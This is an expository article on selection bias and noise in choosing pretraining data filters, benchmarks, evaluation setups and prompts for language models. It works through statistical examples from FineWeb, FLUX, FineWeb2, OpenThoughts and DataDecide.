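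| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.5% | 42.78 |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3–4% | 42.65 |

Together, the three filters removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. Twelve of the other candidates scored between 42.03 and 42.72. Another, based on line length, has a printed score of 42.93, but it appears near the bottom of a list sorted by score, so the number is probably a misprint.

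These scores are very close together, and the list gives no standard deviations, so the noise level has to be assumed. If each benchmark has the 1.06 points of noise from the filtering example, independent across benchmarks, the average of eight benchmarks has noise of about 0.37 points for one training run, or roughly 0.3 for the mean of two runs. With that much noise, the top score among sixteen equally good filters would be about half a point above their average. The best FineWeb filter was only about 0.3 points above average, so at this noise level the 16 scores give almost no information about which filter is best.

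The filters may still work. Testing all three together required new training runs, so luck in the runs used to select each filter did not carry over to the combined score. Penedo and colleagues also trained models on 350 billion tokens to check the pipeline step by step, and the scores rose when they added the new filters.

Several of their decisions reduced selection bias. They trained two models for every version of the data, with different seeds and different random samples of the documents, and compared the averages, which halves the variance from the training run. They chose benchmarks on which models trained on different samples of the same data scored nearly alike. Most importantly, they set the thresholds by looking at histograms. If they had instead tested several cut-offs for each of the 50 statistics on the benchmarks, they would have been choosing among hundreds of noisy scores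 rather than 16.

Two other decisions worked in the opposite direction. To save time, the team cut the large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, which makes the standard error on MMLU almost four times as large. They also used the same benchmarks for the final comparison with rival datasets such as RefinedWeb, C4 and The Pile. The team had used these questions to choose FineWeb's filters, but the rivals' filters had not been chosen this way, so any luck with the questions favours FineWeb. The advantage is probably small, because the comparison used newly trained models and only luck from the questions could carry over. But the same benchmarks had also guided the earlier choices of text extraction and duplicate removal, each of which could have added slightly to the advantage.

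### Sweeps over classifier scores

Li and colleagues tested three cut-offs for a classifier whose examples of good text were model-written answers to instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens and judged them mainly by their average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

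| Share of documents kept | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs. If each task again has about 1 point of noise, the rescaling increases it to between 1.3 and 2 points, depending on the number of answer options. The average of 22 independent tasks would then have noise of up to about 0.4 points. The 2.3-point gap between the strictest and loosest cut-offs is about four times the noise in a difference between two such averages, so it is very likely real. The lead of 10% over 15% is about twice that noise, so it is less certain. In an average over all 53 tasks in the competition, 15% was ahead by 0.1 points.

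The winning cut-off was the strictest in the sweep, so an even stricter one might have been better. Nait Saada and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Easy usually kept rising as they made the filter stricter. But when they used a collection of mathematical web pages as the trusted texts, accuracy dropped at the strict end of the range, perhaps because the selected pages were too specialised.

The choice of trusted texts had a larger effect than the cut-off. With the cut-off fixed at 10%, replacing the instruction answers and explanations with more conventional sources, such as Wikipedia, lowered the average by 3.5 to 6.3 points. A team with compute for only a few more runs would probably gain more by trying other trusted texts than by testing 12% against 10%.

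In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used 1-billion-parameter models to compare keeping the top 10, 15 or 20% of documents in other languages. They ranked the filters on every metric in every language and chose by average rank, so that a lucky score in one language would not determine the choice. But ranking ignores the size of a lead, so 0.04 points counts as much as 4. Their main comparison with unfiltered data uses the 10% cut.

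Messmer and colleagues also included MMLU questions among the examples of good text for their classifiers, and versions of MMLU are among their main benchmarks. They warn that this could bring more benchmark questions into the training data, and they examined that risk. Even if no questions are copied, such a classifier gives higher scores to pages that resemble the test.

*FLUX* goes further in this direction. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, keep a document if either of two classifiers accepts it. One is the classifier from Li and colleagues. For the other, they compared about a million web documents with the training questions of nine benchmarks and labelled the 10% that came closest to any question as good. The two classifiers need a pair of thresholds, and the team chose among five pairs with models of 530 million parameters:

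| Threshold for the first classifier | Threshold for the second | Tokens kept | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.760 | 26.9% | 50.65 |
| 0.200 | 0.635 | 26.4% | 50.28 |
| 0.018 | 0.735 | 31.1% | 50.25 |
| 0.090 | 0.635 | 29.3% | 50.22 |
| 0.018 | 0.700 | 33.3% | 50.12 |

The winning pair leads by 0.37 points, and the other four are within 0.16 points of each other. If each benchmark again has 1.06 points of independent noise, the average of nine benchmarks has 0.35 points of noise. The best of five equally good pairs would then be expected to score 0.41 points above the mean of all five, and the actual winner scored 0.35 points above it. A lead of 0.37 points over the runner-up would occur by luck about one time in five.

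This result depends on the assumed noise of 0.35 points. The five scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the true noise may be lower. If it were 0.1, the winner's lead would be convincing. Repeating the runs for the top two pairs two or three times would show whether the lead is real, using a fraction of the compute needed for the final models.

Gowtham and colleagues point out that the pairs that kept more tokens than the winner scored lower. But every other pair scored lower by definition, including the one that kept fewer tokens. Among the other four, the score does not fall steadily as the share of tokens kept rises.

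The paper's final 530-million-parameter model has an average score of 48.2, compared with 50.65 in the sweep. This drop more likely comes from a difference in how the team calculated the average than from a winner's curse, because the MMLU score is 29.8 in both places.

The comparison between FLUX and the dataset from Li and colleagues is better supported than the choice of thresholds, because it was repeated at three model sizes. FLUX led by 1.1 points at 530 million parameters, 1.1 at 1 billion and 1.4 at 3 billion. Even so, something other than data quality affected these scores. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged lower than the 1-billion-parameter model, by 1.0 points on FLUX and 1.3 on the other dataset, despite training on three times as many tokens. A difference in training, rather than luck, may have caused this drop, but the drop was about three times as large as the lead that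 decided the thresholds.

The FLUX team used the same nine benchmarks to shape a classifier, set the thresholds and measure the result. They removed 243 of the corpus's roughly 62 million documents for overlapping with benchmark questions, so copied questions probably explain little of the gain. The larger concern is that the data suit these nine benchmarks in particular. A gain from that fit would persist across repeated runs, so it isn't selection bias, but it may be smaller on other benchmarks.

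### FineWeb2 and the use of a formula

Unlike English, most languages have few or no benchmarks on which to tune filters. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, wanted to filter web text in more than 1,000 languages but experimented in only nine: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. They trained separate models of 1.46 billion parameters for each language. To choose benchmarks, they trained four models on unfiltered text with different seeds. For most types of task, they kept a benchmark only if the mean score was at least 20 times the standard deviation between those models.

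The first threshold concerned language identification. A classifier predicts the language of a page and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. Earlier datasets each used the same minimum confidence for every language, such as 0.5 or 0.7. But the classifier assigns lower confidence to pages in languages with close relatives, so a fixed minimum can discard good pages in one language and admit misidentified pages in another.

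Penedo and colleagues trained 61 models on 30 billion tokens each to compare minimum confidences within the nine languages. Scores in Arabic and Russian were highest with minimums above 0.8. Scores in Swahili rose from about 9 to at least 11 once the filter removed at least half of the pages, which required a minimum of only about 0.2.

The sweeps also contain evidence about noise, because some of the datasets were nearly identical. In Turkish, removing 5.0, 6.1 and 6.6% of the data gave average scores of 10.3, 9.3 and 10.2. In Arabic, removing 5.4% instead of 5.0% raised the score from 15.4 to 16.1. Across the nine languages, seven neighbouring pairs differ by no more than 1.1% of the data. Assuming such small changes have no real effect, the score differences within these pairs imply noise of about 0.5 points in each score.

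At that noise level, picking the best of seven equally good values inflates the winning score by 0.7 points. In Hindi, the team tested 11 values, and the best scored only 0.4 points above the average score of all 11, less than luck alone would typically produce. The improvement in Swahili is far too large to be explained by luck.

Instead of keeping the best value for each language, the team replaced all nine choices with one formula:

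$$\text{minimum confidence} = \max\{0.3,\; \min\{0.9,\; \text{Med}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}.$$

Here $X$ stands for the confidence scores of all pages in the language. The minimum is one standard deviation below the median, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

In seven of the nine languages, the formula gives a value inside the best-scoring range or within 0.002 of it. It misses in Chinese and Hindi, where the nearest values in the sweep scored 0.3 to 0.7 points below the best, a gap that noise could easily explain. The seven successes are weak evidence for the formula because the team designed it after seeing the sweeps. In Swahili, Russian and Thai, the formula gives one of the two limits, 0.3 or 0.9.

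Setting the cut-offs by a formula inflates scores less than choosing one freely for each language. Suppose that all cut-offs are equally good. With the figures above, choosing among seven values separately in each of nine languages inflates every language's score by 0.7 points. The average over the languages is also 0.7 points too high, because all the scores are biased in the same direction. If the team instead compares ten candidate formulas by their average score over the nine languages, the noise in that average is $0.5/\sqrt{9} \approx 0.17$ points, and the best formula's average is too high by only about 0.26 points.

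The formula still lets the threshold vary between languages, because the median and standard deviation differ. But these are computed from the web pages rather than from benchmark scores, and a large language has so many pages that they contain almost no noise. The disadvantage is that if a language needs an unusual threshold for reasons the confidence scores don't reflect, the formula will miss it. Tuning couldn't find that threshold either if the language has no benchmarks.

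The team treated quality filters in a similar way. They compared five methods of adapting English thresholds to another language:

- use the English threshold unchanged;
- set it the same number of standard deviations from the mean;
- remove the same share of documents as in English;
- remove the most extreme 10%;
- scale it by the ratio of the medians.

They calculated the thresholds from Wikipedia or from web text and tested them on three groups of filters. After they excluded combinations that removed either none of the data or more than 75% of it, 23 options remained, counting the unfiltered baseline once for each group. They trained a model for each option in each of nine languages, 207 models in total, on 29 billion tokens each. Within each group, they chose the method with the best average rank over the nine languages.

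| Filter group | Chosen method | Its average rank | Rank without filtering | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb quality | Most extreme 10%, from Wikipedia | 3.00 | 7.00 | 8 |
| Gopher quality | Same share as in English, from Wikipedia | 3.22 | 6.33 | 8 |
| Gopher repetition | Standard deviations from the mean, from web text | 2.22 | 6.22 | 7 |

Unfiltered text ranked last or nearly last in most languages, which is good evidence that filtering helps. The evidence for the particular methods is weaker. If unfiltered text always came last and seven equally good methods took the other places at random, the best of them would still have an average rank of about 3.0 over nine languages. The winners in the first two groups did no better than that. The winner in the third group did somewhat better than expected by chance, since the best of six equally good methods would have an average rank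 of about 2.7. If the methods in the first two groups are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

To check the whole pipeline, Penedo and colleagues then applied it to five languages that had played no part in its design. They trained models on 100 billion tokens and compared them with models trained on two other multilingual datasets and on unfiltered web text:

| Language | FineWeb2 | Better of the two rivals | Unfiltered text |
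|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.0 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Indonesian | 20.3 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Italian | 18.6 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 21.8 | 18.0 | 16.1 |
| Vietnamese | 21.1 | 19.7 | 17.1 |

FineWeb2 scored 2.4 to 5.7 points higher than unfiltered text in all five new languages, so luck in the nine design languages cannot explain most of the benefit of filtering. It scored higher than other multilingual datasets in three of the five new languages and eight of the nine design languages. Tuning may have given it an advantage in the design languages, but five new languages are too few to tell, and its 0.1-point loss in German is well within the noise. These comparisons test the whole pipeline, including duplicate removal and the repetition of selected documents, so they do not show how much the thresholds contributed.

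These languages serve the same purpose as a held-out benchmark. Unlike new questions in the old languages, they also show whether the rules work on text with different vocabulary and grammar, as they must in a pipeline for 1,000 languages.

### Thresholds chosen on small models

All these teams chose thresholds using models that were smaller, or were trained on far fewer tokens, than the models later trained on the data. This can lead to a wrong choice even without noise. Repeating the small runs reduces selection bias, but if the best threshold differs between small and large models, more small runs will only make the team more confident in the wrong threshold.

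Small experiments can underestimate the harm that duplicates do in a large training run, and repeating the experiments does not correct the error. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which 100 crawls contain the same pages, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. A sample of 28 billion tokens, the size of their filter experiments, would contain 0.14 copies of each page on average, so duplicates would be rare and removing them would hardly matter. A sample of 1 trillion tokens would contain five copies of each page. The team therefore tested duplicate removal on 350 billion tokens.

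Strict filters cause a similar problem because they leave less text. Suppose a collection has 1 trillion tokens, and a team compares keeping 5% with keeping 50%. A test run of 28 billion tokens doesn't need to repeat any documents under either filter, so the stricter one may score higher because its text is better. A final run of 1 trillion tokens would need to go through the stricter selection 20 times but the looser one only twice, and the test run doesn't measure how much that repetition would hurt the model.

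Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately excluded this effect by using only shares large enough to train on without repetition, so their results reflect the quality of the selected text and not its quantity. Messmer and colleagues partly included it by training models on 70 billion tokens, where almost no text was repeated, and on 119 billion, where more of it was. Li and colleagues' competition controls for it by making the pool of raw text about 57 times as large as the training run at every model size, so a filter that leaves too little text for a large model also leaves too little for a small one.

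Under those conditions, small models' scores predicted those of larger models well. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes. Scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. The smallest runs can therefore help discard bad methods using less than 1% of the computing time of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs. But a high correlation across ten different methods doesn't guarantee the right order among cut-offs that differ by a few tenths of a point, as in FLUX. Li and colleagues also could not test every method at the larger sizes.

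There is also a theoretical reason to expect strict filtering to matter less as training improves. Nait Saada and colleagues consider a model that will be used on ordinary, messy text. If training were perfect, the best training data would be that same kind of text, because it matches what the model will face. Cleaner data can do better only because real training is imperfect and models learn more easily from clean examples. If larger models and longer training reduce that imperfection, the best cut-off for such uses could become looser with scale. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, whose questions are unlike typical web text, and it gives no estimate of the scale at which the best cut-off would change.

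A team can look for such a change by training models of several sizes with each of its two or three leading cut-offs, increasing the number of tokens and the amount of repetition towards those of the final run. If the strict cut-off's lead shrinks steadily as the models grow, it is probably too strict for the final model, even if its small-scale score was accurate.

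## When the average and the single benchmarks disagree

The teams that chose filtering thresholds mostly compared averages over several benchmarks. The threshold with the highest average can still be the worst on one of them. The scores below are invented and contain no noise, so every difference between the thresholds is real.

| Threshold | Academic knowledge | Science questions | Sentence completion | Physical common sense | Mean score | Mean rank |
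|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 33 | 45 | 56 | 70 | 51.0 | 2.50 |
| Medium | 35 | 47 | 55 | 73 | 52.5 | 1.50 |
| Strict | 34 | 55 | 51 | 72 | 53.0 | 2.00 |

The strict threshold has the highest mean score but the lowest score on sentence completion, 5 points behind the loose threshold. Its mean is highest because it leads the medium threshold by 8 points in science. The medium threshold beats it on the other three benchmarks and has the best mean rank (the average of its positions on the four benchmarks).

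Benchmarks on which scores vary widely have the most influence on the mean score. The mean rank avoids this but depends on which other settings are compared. Suppose the team adds three even stricter thresholds that all score between 47 and 55 in science and below both the medium and strict thresholds on everything else. The medium threshold drops from second to fifth place in science, and its mean rank worsens to 2.25. The strict threshold stays at 2.00 and now wins, although none of the original scores have changed. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, treats such reversals as a flaw in relative ranking.

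*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) mentions one compromise between the two methods, which sorts scores into bins one percentage point wide and gives all scores in a bin the same rank, so that tiny leads count less. But every method implies a judgement about how much a point on one benchmark is worth compared with a point on another. A team that makes this judgement after seeing the scores can pick the method that favours the setting it prefers.

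### The FineWeb-Edu threshold

FineWeb-Edu contains the pages of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues first had the language model Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. A page earned its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third for being coherent and suitable for school use, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material. The instructions focused on primary and middle school material so that the model would not favour highly technical pages. The team then trained the classifier, a smaller model, to reproduce these ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.

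The team tested several minimum ratings by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens, and a minimum of 3 gave the best average score. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the team's web report, higher minimums improved scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Penedo and colleagues therefore describe 3 as the best trade-off. The web report instead lists 1.82 billion parameters and 8 billion tokens from a single crawl for these test runs.

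In a longer training run of 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. Hugging Face noticed a slight loss on HellaSwag. The average over eight benchmarks rose by about 2 points, and the gains on ARC and MMLU contributed nearly all of that, $(11 + 4)/8 \approx 1.9$ points. The OpenBookQA score also rose, so scores on some of the other five benchmarks probably fell slightly.

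An 11-point gain on ARC is far too large to be luck, and the losses also seem to reflect a real change in what the model learned. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The filter improved perplexity on arXiv papers from 32.3 to 23.4 but worsened it on Reddit posts from 23.8 to 29.9. Even within Wikipedia, perplexity improved on mathematics articles and worsened on those about culture and the arts. With more training runs, we could measure this trade-off more precisely, but it would still be there.

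The best threshold therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. If the average had included more tests like HellaSwag, a minimum of 2 might have scored highest, and with more tests like MMLU, a minimum of 4 might have. The team also released a version with a minimum of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. The dataset's public description, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, reports that this version performs worse than the stricter one but better than FineWeb.

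### OpenThoughts and the loss in science

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to build a fine-tuning dataset for reasoning in mathematics, code and science. They worked through the steps of the pipeline in order, from finding questions to choosing a teacher model to write the worked answers. For each option at each step, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. They generally kept the option with the highest average over eight benchmarks, three in mathematics, three in code and two in science.

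The comparison of teachers for the code questions shows the effect of this rule:

| Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Science | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |

QwQ-32B had the highest average score but not the highest score in science. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their final recipe is not the best one for science, which they attribute to choosing by average performance.

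The choice of teacher does not depend much on how the average is weighted. Science makes up a quarter of the average, and it would have to make up more than 62% for DeepSeek-R1 to have the higher score. QwQ-32B's 1.9-point loss in science is also uncertain, because the reported standard errors imply an error of about 1.0 point in that difference, without counting random variation between training runs. For the mathematics questions, QwQ-32B was 6.5 points ahead in science and 4.0 points behind in code, so it is not simply a poor teacher of science.

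Elsewhere in the pipeline, the average and the science score may have disagreed only by chance. For the science questions, the team compared nine combinations of duplicate removal and number of answers per question. The combination with the highest average was 0.7 points above the mean of all nine. With the reported standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5, the best of nine equally good combinations would be about 0.6 points above the mean by chance. The combination with the highest science score ranked fifth by average. Its science score was 1.2 points higher than that of the combination with the best average, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.3.

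Guha and colleagues did not use four other benchmarks until these experiments were over. On three of these benchmarks, their final model scored higher than all eight comparison models. On the fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions from a very hard expert test called Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 10.2%, lower than six of the eight. All nine models scored below 13%, so this result may mean little.

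### Why averaging removes only part of the noise

An average over many benchmarks is less noisy than a single score, but how much less depends on whether the benchmarks share their luck. Let the noise on each of $m$ benchmarks have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the noise on any two benchmarks for the same model. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

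If the benchmarks are independent, $r$ is zero and the variance falls to $\sigma^2/m$. Otherwise, it never falls below $r\sigma^2$, however many benchmarks the team adds.

Item noise is roughly independent between benchmarks because they contain different questions. Run noise can be correlated between them because all the scores come from the same trained model. If a lucky seed makes that model generally better, many of its scores rise together.

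In the filtering example, each score had a noise variance of 1.12, of which 0.64 came from the training run. Suppose that half of this run variance, 0.32, is common to all benchmarks. The average of eight benchmarks then has a variance of $0.32 + 0.80/8 = 0.42$, so its noise is 0.65 points. If the noise were independent across benchmarks, it would be 0.37 points. The best average among ten equally good settings is then too high by 1.0 points instead of 0.6. Adding more benchmarks could not bring the noise below 0.57 points, but training each setting with several seeds could. The noise estimates for FineWeb and FLUX assumed independence, so they may be too low.

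Averaging can also hide real differences. In the invented table, the thresholds' science scores differ by up to 10 points, but their means differ by only 2 because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. So an average can be worse than a single benchmark at distinguishing settings, even though it is less noisy.

### Which benchmarks can rank small models

Teams usually choose data by comparing small models, so they need benchmarks that rank small models in the same order as large ones trained on the same data. To test this, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Some collections differed only in their filters, such as whether they kept the top 10% or 20% of documents.

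The 25 collections form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the collection that scored higher with small models also scored higher with 1-billion-parameter models, whose scores they averaged over three seeds. They call the share of pairs where the two agreed decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Ranking the collections by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten benchmarks gave a decision accuracy of about 80% with roughly 2% of the compute. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

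The 80% figure may be too optimistic for neighbouring thresholds because, like the high correlations that Li and colleagues found, it comes partly from comparing very different data. However, some misses may come from noise in the 1-billion-parameter models' scores rather than from errors in the small models' predictions. For some collections, those scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds, so the supposedly correct winner of a close pair could be wrong.

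The amount of compute needed for useful rankings differed greatly between benchmarks. ARC-Easy gave useful rankings with 1/100,000 of the compute used for the largest models, while HellaSwag needed far more than ARC-Easy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, small models did barely better than guessing.

Heineman and colleagues used the same family of models to find out why. They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores of a group of models, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints of a training run, divided by the mean of those scores. Neither alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it. A benchmark is of little use unless its scores vary more between models than between checkpoints of the same run.

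The table lists the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models. Its last column replaces the usual score with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
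| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 27.9 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Several single benchmarks ranked the models more reliably than the average of all 30. TriviaQA is a clear exception to the general pattern, because its ratio is high but its decision accuracy is mediocre. For a team comparing filters with 150-million-parameter models, a lower score on ARC-Easy is much stronger evidence against a filter than a lower score on SocialIQA.

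Bits per byte helps because it changes gradually, whereas accuracy stays the same until the correct answer becomes more probable than the wrong ones. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure at both model sizes, so the last column does not show that bits per byte predicts the accuracy of large models. Magnusson and colleagues tested that directly by ranking small models by the probability of the correct answer. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

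Discarding questions can also help. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. Of 20 subjects with wrong or faulty answers in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so the method finds some bad questions. But choosing the best subjects is also selection, so the gain could be smaller with a new set of training collections.

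### One setting, many settings or selected benchmarks

A team that tests ten thresholds on eight benchmarks can choose the threshold with the best average score, report the best threshold for each benchmark, or choose one threshold and report only the benchmarks on which that threshold did well.

To compare the bias, suppose that the ten thresholds and a rival dataset are all equally good. Each score has 1.06 points of noise, independent across benchmarks, and the team trained one model on the rival dataset. The true lead over the rival is zero, but the team would report these leads on average:

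| What the team reports | Average lead over the rival |
|---|---|
| One threshold, all eight benchmarks | 0.6 points |
| The best threshold for each benchmark | 1.6 points |
| One threshold, its best four benchmarks | 1.7 points |
| One threshold, its best two benchmarks | 2.3 points |

The second figure is higher than the first because averaging reduces the bias only if the team averages before it chooses. For the same reason, a separate cut-off for each language in FineWeb2 would inflate scores more than a single formula would. If part of the run noise is common to all benchmarks, as in the earlier calculation, the first figure rises to 1.0 and the second does not change.

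Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark makes sense if the team will build a separate model for each use and test each one on new questions. If the team won't build separate models, the reported scores come from different models, and no single model achieves them all.

Choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores can inflate the result most, because it favors benchmarks where the team had good luck or its rival had bad luck. It also hides real losses on the benchmarks left out. In the invented table, the strict threshold beats the medium one by half a point on average, but a paper that showed only the science benchmark would report a lead of 8 points. Those scores contain no noise, so repeating the runs would not shrink that lead.

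The choice of benchmarks already affected model rankings before today's language models. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite, and averaged them over every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first across the 70 sets. On Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks that the paper ranks separately. The analysis doesn't separate noise from real differences in ability, so some of these differences in ranking may be due to noise.

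Dehghani and colleagues argue that averaging favours models that are decent at everything, even if users need one that excels at a single task. They also warn that in fields without a standard benchmark suite, such as recommender systems, researchers can choose tasks that suit their own model. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a study of time-series classification, still cites this sensitivity to task choice as a reason to study which smaller sets of datasets preserve model rankings.

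### The evaluation setup is a setting too

After a team has fixed its models and benchmarks, it must still decide how to ask the questions and how to turn the answers into a score. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied eight such decisions with 26 two-billion-parameter models and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. The models differed only in their training data.

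In one example, they ranked six Norwegian models with two evaluation setups. Both setups gave the model five solved examples and used the best of several prompts for each task, but they differed in these respects:

| Decision | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Question format | The model scores each answer text without seeing the alternatives | The model sees all the answers and picks a letter |
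| Measure | Share of correct answers | Probability of the correct answer |
| Adjustment for answer length | None | Divide by number of characters |
| Rescaling | Chance becomes 0, a perfect score 1 | Every task gets the same mean and spread |
| Average | Over categories of tasks | Over single tasks |

The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With six models and no ties, 12 of the 15 pairs changed order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web corpus, was first under setup A and last under setup B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. A team choosing a training corpus could have justified opposite decisions with the same models and tasks, depending on the setup.

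Rescaling the benchmark scores can by itself change which setting has the highest average. In the invented table, giving each benchmark the same mean and spread puts the medium threshold first, because its small leads in knowledge and physical common sense then count for more. This rescaling would also amplify noise on a benchmark where all models otherwise score alike.

For the Norwegian multiple-choice tasks, the options that Qian and colleagues list combine into up to 1,296 setups. Many would give similar results, so there are fewer than 1,296 independent tries. Still, a team that chose its setup after seeing which one favoured its corpus would have far more freedom than a team that swept five thresholds.

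Qian and colleagues propose choosing a setup by criteria that don't depend on which model wins. Scores should rise as training continues, the best model should score well above chance relative to the noise, and the ranking of models should stay similar from one checkpoint to the next. By these criteria, using several prompts and including five solved examples were consistently useful. For small models, hiding the alternative answers and measuring the probability of the correct one worked better than having the model pick a letter and counting correct answers, but the second method became more competitive as models grew.

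Qian and colleagues point out that the single best setup could rank first because of small differences in these criteria, so they also average the results for each option over all combinations of the other decisions. Even after averaging, the criteria can favor a setup that ranks models very consistently but measures something other than the ability the team cares about.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, address both noise and this question of validity. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Their program then gives each new model the questions that reveal most about its ability. To test validity, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same ability. On MMLU, the method predicted ranks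 better than a random sample of questions did, and its scores varied less between checkpoints, even with one-fiftieth as many questions.

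## Choosing prompts, checkpoints and random seeds

A team has to train a model for each filtering threshold it compares, but trying another prompt requires only another evaluation, and a single training run can produce dozens of checkpoints. Researchers therefore try many prompts and checkpoints, often on validation sets with a few hundred questions or fewer, and the resulting selection bias can reach several points.

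The earlier formula has a shorter form that makes these choices easier to compare. Suppose that for any two candidates, exactly one is right on a share $d$ of the $n$ questions. The part of the item noise that they don't share is then $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$, whatever their accuracy, and for $K$ equally good candidates

$$\text{selection bias} = \kappa(K)\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

With ten candidates and 20% disagreement, this gives 1.5 points on 1,000 questions and 4.9 points on 100.

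### Prompts and the examples used to choose them

Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. By 2021, several papers had reported impressive few-shot results, but many had used far more labelled examples to choose the prompt's wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) tested few-shot learning with no labelled examples beyond those few.

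Perez and colleagues asked nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, for 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth. Each kind had 12 candidate prompts on average, and the models saw five solved examples. They tried two ways of choosing a prompt using only those five examples. Cross-validation leaves out one example at a time and tests how well the model predicts its answer from the others. Minimum description length measures how well the model predicts each answer from the examples before it, so a prompt scores well if the model learns quickly with it. They averaged each measure over all 120 orders of the examples.

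Both methods did only slightly better than a random choice. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, which left them 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, versus 9% for guessing. With most of the smaller models, it beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly improve the results.

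The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat too large, because Perez and colleagues used accuracy on the same test questions, about 120 for each kind of fact, both to pick the best prompt and to score it. If 12 equally good prompts disagreed on 10% of those questions, the best one would look 3.3 points better than it is. The prompts they tested differed in quality, so the true inflation should be smaller.

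If a prompt was chosen with a thousand labelled examples, its score doesn't show what a model can do with five. Fresh test questions would not reveal this problem in the earlier papers, because the chosen prompt may be better and its score may hold up on new questions. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should count validation examples as part of the data, and compare methods that choose prompts this way with ordinary training on all the examples.

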